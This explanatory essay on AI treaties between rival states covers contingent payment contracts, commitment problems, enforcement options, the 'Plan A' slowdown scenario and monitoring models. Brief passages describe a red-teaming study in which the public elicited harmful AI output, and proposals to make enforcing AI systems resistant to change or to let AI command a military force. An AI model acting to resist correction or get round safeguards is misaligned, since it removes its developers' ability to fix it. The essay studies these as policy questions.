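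Two governments can base a contract on a benchmark score if they disagree about how likely that score is, even if they do not both accept that a high score means AGI. But a sceptic who thinks developers train models for the tests will expect high scores too. Developers can also withhold their best models. A leader would want the highest possible score if it gained from early AGI, and a low one if it owed a payment. Secret questions and joint testing would make it harder to train models for the tests, but would do little about a model that the testers did not know existed.

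Task length, the measure that METR uses, is closer to what the states disagree about, because a sceptic may well doubt that AI will soon complete a month-long project on its own. But testers have to know how long the same projects take skilled people, so a one-month threshold would require people to spend months doing them. The two governments could also argue about which projects to include.

Computing power is the easiest of the five to check from outside, because data centres are large and a state can raise its total only by acquiring chips, but it is a poor measure of ability. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI even if the computing power used for training were capped. A follower with a much more efficient method could therefore have the more capable AI while still counting as behind under the contract.

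Revenue works well as a measure when the payments are a share of it. A state that owes 20 percent of its AI income owes more when that income rises, so there is no threshold to argue about, although the state might still book the income elsewhere. National growth is harder to link to AI, and Argentina's securities show that a government's control over its own statistics can affect what it owes. Both measures also respond late. If AI doubled the size of the economy every year, everyone would notice, but by then the leading state might be too powerful for anyone to make it pay.

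A panel can consider evidence that nobody anticipated when the treaty was written, and developers cannot train a model in advance to pass its review. But the states would fight over who sits on it. If each side appointed half the members, the panel could split evenly whenever the answer mattered, and a neutral member added to break ties would in effect decide alone. Finke warns that states may weigh risks differently from an expert council and see its power as a loss of sovereignty. He suggests it could rule on specific questions instead. For AGI, the panel might decide whether a system had completed certain projects under certain conditions, and the treaty would specify what happens next.

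### Duties tied to capabilities

A met condition can trigger duties as well as payments. Under an if-then commitment, if an AI system shows a specified dangerous capability, its developer must have specified safeguards in place or stop. Some AI companies already have such safety policies.

Such a commitment can appeal to governments with different forecasts. Suppose a safety duty would reduce each state's payoff by 10 units and apply only once AI could carry out major cyberattacks on its own. A leader that gave this an 80 percent chance would expect to lose 8 units, while a follower that gave it a 10 percent chance would expect to lose only 1. The follower could sign because it expected to give up little, and the leader would get the follower's restraint in the situation the leader feared.

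States have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do if they are paid for being ahead, but a reason to hide it if it would bring a burdensome duty. To hide it, they might test less thoroughly or keep a dangerous model for internal use. If the same test result brought both a payment and a duty, the two incentives would partly cancel out.

Finke considers international limits on systems with particular capabilities, such as copying themselves without help or doing a large fraction of today's mental work. He thinks such limits are possible but sees two obstacles. Nobody has a definition of capability levels that developers couldn't get around, and states may disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict. He finds it more promising to cap the computing power used for training and agree on conditions for raising the cap.

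He grades possible conditions on whether they accurately reflect the danger, whether states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether past treaties offer a precedent. The table shows his grades for five conditions.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit expires | Low | High | Medium | High |
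| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and other preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

No condition is both highly accurate and easy to verify. A fixed date is easy to verify, for example, but AI may be no safer when the date arrives, and developers could spend the last months preparing to restart at full speed. A state that wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident to prevent a no-incidents condition from being met.

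Even a well-designed safety test can give different answers depending on who runs it. Finke describes a 2025 experiment in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days.

Past treaties offer little help. Finke examined arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and none of them specified criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave, and states have disputed even withdrawals. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing hostile American policy, but the United States still considers North Korea bound by it.

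Finke therefore recommends that states impose the limit first and agree on the exit conditions later. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the states could not accept them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

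This would prevent the argument over exit conditions from delaying the limit. But a government that wanted to race could reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests that approval by only some signatories might be enough, though the great powers are unlikely to accept a rule that lets others overrule them.

His recommendation also assumes that states have similar beliefs about AI's benefits and that their views of the risks will converge as the risks become clearer. He therefore ranks accuracy first, sovereignty second and verifiability third. States with different prior beliefs have a reason to rank verifiability higher, because under a condition such as "enough progress on safety", each could conclude that the evidence supported its own view.

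### A prize for being ahead

A contract that rewards the state that is ahead gives both states a reason to keep racing until the measurement, and clearer definitions cannot solve this problem. Under a winner-take-all contract for 100 units, being ahead is worth 100 units more than being behind. Under the 75–25 contract, it is worth 50 more, half as much. The race that the contract replaces destroys a fifth of the gains, so winning it is worth 80 units more than losing. The 75–25 contract therefore removes only three eighths of the incentive to win.

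In general, a risk-neutral state will pay for an extra effort if

increase in its chance of being ahead × gap between the two shares > cost of the effort.

Suppose a new data centre would cost 2 units and raise a state's chance of being ahead by 5 percentage points. Under the 75–25 contract that increase is worth 2.5 units, so each state builds one. The two data centres cancel out, and each state is still 80 percent sure that it will be ahead. Paying for the data centre lowers the contract's value to each state from 65 units to 63, which is less than the 64 it expected from the all-out race the contract was supposed to prevent.

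The states cannot fix this by shrinking the gap a little, because they need to promise at least 73.3 units to whichever is ahead, and at that level the data centre is still worth more than it costs. A sliding scale, in which each state's share rises gradually with its measured position, would help with a different problem. Neither state could gain a large sum by moving a result just past a threshold, as Argentina could, but both would still gain something from every improvement in their position.

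The states would do better to bet on something that neither can change by spending more. The date of AGI would qualify if that is what they disagree about and neither controls the pace of the project. They could also combine the contract with a cap on computing power, so that neither could improve its position by building more data centres. But they would then compete over algorithms, which are easier to improve in secret.

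Another option is to measure soon after signing. A test within three months, for example, would leave too little time to build a data centre to influence the result. An early test could settle a dispute about which state has the better models now, but it would not help a follower that is confident because it expects to catch up over the next ten years.

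## Would the state that pulls ahead still pay?

Contingent contracts usually require a state to pay after it has become stronger. Suppose a contract gives 75 units to whichever state is ahead on a set date and 25 to the other. The leader then has to hand over those 25 units just when it has least to fear from refusing. An indisputable trigger would not solve this, because a government can admit that it owes a payment and still not make it.

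### Why agreeing about the odds is not enough

Fearon listed this inability to commit to future terms as one cause of war. In 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell gave the standard account of how a rapid shift in power can create this inability, even between states that know everything about each other.

In an invented example, AGI will be worth 100 units, and a conflict at any time would destroy a fifth of that. Both governments agree that the follower has a 40 percent chance of winning if it fights now, but only a 5 percent chance once the leader has pulled ahead. Fighting is therefore worth 32 units to the follower now, but only 4 later. The leader promises it 40 units, which would leave both better off than fighting. But once the leader is ahead, it has no reason to pay more than 4, and the follower knows this. The leader can prevent a conflict only by handing over at least 28 units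 immediately, which together with the 4 expected later would match the value of fighting now. If power shifted more slowly, a series of small payments might be enough.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a similar promise, by the United States to its rivals, not to use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find that the usual ways of making a promise believable work poorly here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States. Even a gesture of goodwill that requires a large sacrifice proves little, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same sacrifice to avoid an attack in the meantime. Governments also change, and even the same leaders may want different things once they are close to dominance.

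*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same problem for a deal that would guarantee both the United States and China a share of future power and resources. Once either country has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share.

However, the promise does not have to be completely reliable. In the example, the follower would accept the promise if it thought the leader was at least 78 percent likely to pay. Patell and Guest add that rivals may doubt that AI can give anyone overwhelming power, or may expect such power to be temporary, in which case the leader needs to do less to convince them that it will pay.

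### How much the stronger state has to hand over

The state that is ahead would give up 50 of the 100 units under an even split, but only 25 under a 75–25 contract. Suppose both states have learned which of them is ahead and know its chance of winning a renewed race. If that race would still destroy a fifth of the gains, a leading state with a 90 percent chance of winning would expect to get 72 units by breaking the contract. It would therefore break an even split but keep the 75–25 contract.

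| Share of the state that is ahead | What it hands over | It gains by racing if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 62.5% |
| 70 | 30 | 87.5% |
| 75 | 25 | 94% |
| 80 | 20 | Never |

Contingent terms can therefore hold without an enforcer while the other state can still challenge the leader. They are much less useful if the lead is overwhelming, because a state that could take everything without a fight would gain 20 units by breaking even the 80–20 contract.

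The larger share also has to go to the state that is stronger when the payment is due, which a contract based on dates may not ensure. The larger timing bet gave the leader 78 units if AGI came early but only 27 if it came late. If the two states had even odds of winning by then, the leader would expect 40 units from racing and would have a reason to break the contract. The smaller bet, a 70–30 split for early AGI and 50–50 for late, avoids this problem because, on the odds in that example, each state would get more by keeping the contract than by racing, whether AGI came early or late.

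### Five ways to enforce a deal

Forethought suggests several ways for the United States and China to enforce a deal when no court or government stands above them.

One option is for both states to grow in proportion, so that neither pulls far ahead, and to retaliate against even small violations. In an invented example, cooperation gives each state 10 units a year. Cheating brings a single gain of 15 units, but retaliation cuts the cheater's income to 8 units a year from the next year on. At a discount rate of 5 percent, losing 2 units a year is equivalent to losing 40 units today, so the state would lose by cheating. At 20 percent, the loss is equivalent to only 10 units, so an impatient government would cheat.

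Retaliation also requires each state to see what the other is doing, and it fails if a single violation could be decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty dealt with a similar danger by limiting defences, which kept both superpowers vulnerable. Forethought fears that a state could build up the key AI technologies in secret. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, restrictions built into chips could even help a state that had secretly learned to get around them, because the other state might need longer to disable them on its own chips. A 75–25 contract is also hard to reconcile with balanced growth, because the state with three times the resources could use them to pull further ahead.

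Another option is to agree on less at a time. The first deal might cover only resources that states could use within 20 years, with new talks near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know what Antarctica's resources were worth. But whichever state is stronger at each renegotiation can demand better terms, so both states have a reason to race before the talks. Intelsat's members managed to renegotiate, but its leading state kept a veto and did not have to fear for its survival.

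The states could also give AI systems the power to enforce the terms. A system might retaliate against any violation, even when its own government would rather not, or damage its own country's assets if that government broke the deal. The rival would have to be sure that the system would do this. As Patell and Guest point out, nobody can yet make AI reliably refuse a request, and someone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo its training. The rival would also have to know that no other powerful systems were hidden elsewhere, and that this one would not help build a successor without the same limits. Making AI hard to change is also dangerous, since its developers may need to correct it.

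With a jointly built enforcer, the deal would not rely on each state to punish itself. Forethought imagines an impartial military force, controlled by AI and strong enough to deter either side. In the past, any such force would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought hopes that joint design could make the AI's motives tamper-proof and easy to check. If that hope proved wrong, the two countries would have built a force that neither could resist. They would also have to finish it before either became strong enough to do without it. And the state with the better AI engineers might understand the system's weaknesses better than its partner.

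The remaining option is to merge parts of the two countries' work. Members of the European Union gradually combined functions such as trade policy and, for some, their currency, partly to make conflict harder to imagine. Forethought cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop the most advanced AI jointly. A state that depended on its partner's chips, data centres or staff would lose something by leaving. Merging is the closest of the five options to a joint project, but such dependence takes time to build. If all the computers were in the leader's territory, the follower would depend on the leader much more than the reverse.

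Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not, and suggests combining several methods. It also notes that a deal can be worth making even if it might collapse. In its logarithmic model, a government with an even chance of winning would accept an even split even if it thought there was up to a 46 percent chance that its rival would take everything anyway. A government that was 80 percent sure of winning would tolerate only about a 13 percent chance. These limits are calculated from the model and are not published results.

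### Paying early and pledging assets

The leader could pay before it becomes stronger, so that the follower wouldn't have to rely on a promise. But it can pay only with what it already has, and any lump sum leaves the follower free to keep racing. Giving the follower computer chips would at least help it resist if the leader later turned against it.

The leader can pledge assets that it recovers if it keeps the agreement and forfeits if it cheats. Patell and Guest consider such pledges one of the more promising ways to make restraint believable, because pledges do not rely on public anger or on other countries' power to punish. The assets still have to be worth more than the leader could gain by cheating.

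Suppose the United States pledged $3 trillion, a tenth of a $30 trillion economy, to guarantee that a rival would receive a quarter of the extra income from AGI. In the optimistic growth example given earlier, that income reached $180 trillion a year after ten years, so the rival would be owed $45 trillion a year and the pledge would cover 24 days of payments. In the sceptical example, the extra income was $180 billion a year, and the same pledge would cover about 67 years. Money pledged today is therefore almost worthless as security if the promised payments are huge, though it works well if they are modest. Forethought makes the same point about private deals, where an escrow account cannot hold wealth that its owner does not have yet.

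A pledged asset is a better guarantee if its value rises with the gains from AGI, as a data centre's might. But someone has to hold it where the leading state cannot take it back. Gold in a neutral bank would be safe from a lawsuit, but a state with superintelligent AI might still be able to seize it.

### What Plan A asks of the two states

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published Plan A, which relies on both balanced growth and pledged assets. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China as part of a deal among all the major powers.

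The two states would make a deal in 2029. Each would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. *A short summary of AI 2040* adds that companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but could keep the parameters private. Development would slow, pause around the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040.

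Each country would also put its new data centres where its rival could easily seize or destroy them. America's would be in Mongolia and China's in Canada, and each country's chips would need regular "continue" messages from the other country. If either side broke the deal, both would expect to lose their data centres, an arrangement called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

Plan A therefore tries to keep either state from becoming dominant, rather than counting on a dominant state to meet its obligations, and it uses pledges that gain value as AI does. The leader would give up much of its lead. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports that the United States' share of the world's AI computing power would fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China's would rise from 8 percent to 20 percent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility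 for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington would probably reject the concessions that would attract Beijing, and that Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

The threat of destruction may also be hard to believe. Suppose the United States cheated. China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could join the race. If the data centres were destroyed, both countries would still have some chips in protected storage, in about the same proportions as before the deal, so China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having about a tenth. To stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat and suggests letting highly reliable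 AI decide.

If neither side carried out the threat, the plan could make a renewed race more dangerous. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

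A 2026 critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of this destruction. In the scenario, when a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to learn on the job, American regulators want to ban it and Chinese ones don't. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree to a ban. The critique also points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI project had begun. A government might therefore destroy its rival's data centres by mistake, or hesitate until it was too late.

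Plan A allows somewhat for uncertainty about dates, because its restrictions depend partly on what AI can do. But its main terms do not give a larger share to whichever state forecast the date correctly, and *A short summary of AI 2040* regrets that the plan's authors say little about what would happen if progress were slower than they expect. According to Friedman, they expect China's leaders to change their view once the stakes become clear. The plan thus depends on the two governments' beliefs converging, which could happen too late. Friedman also reports that individual authors give the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that they see about a 48 percent chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

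### How long there is to catch a cheat

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how a pause could become less stable even if both states obey it. Its November 2026 model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that later began a secret programme could therefore use more computing power to reach the leader's frozen level. Inspectors would have less time to respond, even though the gap they see between the two states' AI had not changed.

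In the model, the states can deter such a programme only if they pay for enough monitoring. Let w be the number of months the leader has to respond, and let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect a secret programme. Deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w, where 0.383 measures how tempting it is to cheat. In the main example, each state gains 1.5 units from cooperating and monitoring costs it 27 units for each unit of m, so neither will pay for an m above 0.056.

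| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed | Will both states pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation is possible until month 18.9, when the follower needs only 6.9 months to catch up. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is possible until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the states never agree to a pause. If restarting the leader's programme takes two months, cooperation is possible only until month 10.9. If the states also agree to match their safety research and can verify this, cooperation becomes more valuable and is possible until month 25.5.

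These dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last, because Gan chose the governments' payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and took several technical inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The main example assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable. In the same simulation, a follower that secretly overtook the leader would still lose the race to build the most advanced AI, because the leader would pass it again after the pause. If only winning that race mattered, the follower would gain much less from cheating.

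The mechanism is more reliable than the dates, provided computing power keeps growing. It poses a risk to Plan A, whose pause would last five years, and to any agreement between closely matched rivals. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Capping data centres would slow the follower's progress, but Plan A calls for more computing power for safety research.

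In this model, monitoring can deter cheating even when cheating would probably succeed. With just enough monitoring to deter it in the main example, a secret programme would still succeed about 68 percent of the time. A state would hold back only because failure would bring back a costly race. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about detection and puts a secret project's chance of success in its scenario at less than 10 percent. But a state might run one anyway if it had little to lose from being caught.

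### When the states disagree about who will owe the money

Confident governments may care too little about enforcement. Suppose two risk-neutral states sign the 75–25 contract, each 80 percent sure that it will be ahead. Each sees a 20 percent chance that it will be owed 25 units, so it values a guarantee of that payment at 5. Each would value the contract at 65 units if it were enforced, but at 80 if it were unenforceable and whichever state was ahead could keep everything without a race. Both might therefore sign without insisting on strong enforcement. The state that fell behind would discover its mistake when it was least able to correct it, and might attack or restart its programme while it still could. More cautious governments would value the guarantee more, because they would worry more about falling behind.

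A sceptical government may refuse to pay for inspections, as it would refuse a joining fee, because the cost is fixed and the gains it expects are small. A leader that expected large gains could pay the whole bill. But the leader would find it harder to compensate the follower for revealing secrets, a risk that Friedman sees as a major obstacle for China.

Doubt about the danger can be even more damaging. In Gan's main example, both governments believe a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. If one of them put the risk at 25 percent, with the other inputs unchanged, it would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat. Monitoring strict enough to deter it would cost each state 1.15 units, but the doubtful state would pay no more than 1.05, so the pause could not begin. The 25 percent case is calculated from Gan's formulas and is not a published result.

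China's confidence that it will catch up could also keep it out of Plan A. The critique of the plan notes that China leads the United States in many industries, including batteries and industrial robots, and may not believe that an American lead of several months in AI threatens it. One of the plan's authors replied that such confidence would significantly weaken the argument that China would want a deal, though it might make the United States more willing to make one. If both countries expected to win, neither would have fear of losing as a reason to accept the plan.

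Confident rivals can find a pause easier to accept than a division of the gains. Gan's model assumes that a pause preserves each state's expected share of control. If each government expected a 60 percent share, both could still support the pause until month 31.8, again by calculation from his formulas. Their expected shares would add up to 120 percent, but they would not have to resolve that disagreement until the pause ended, when both would have far more computing power to race with.
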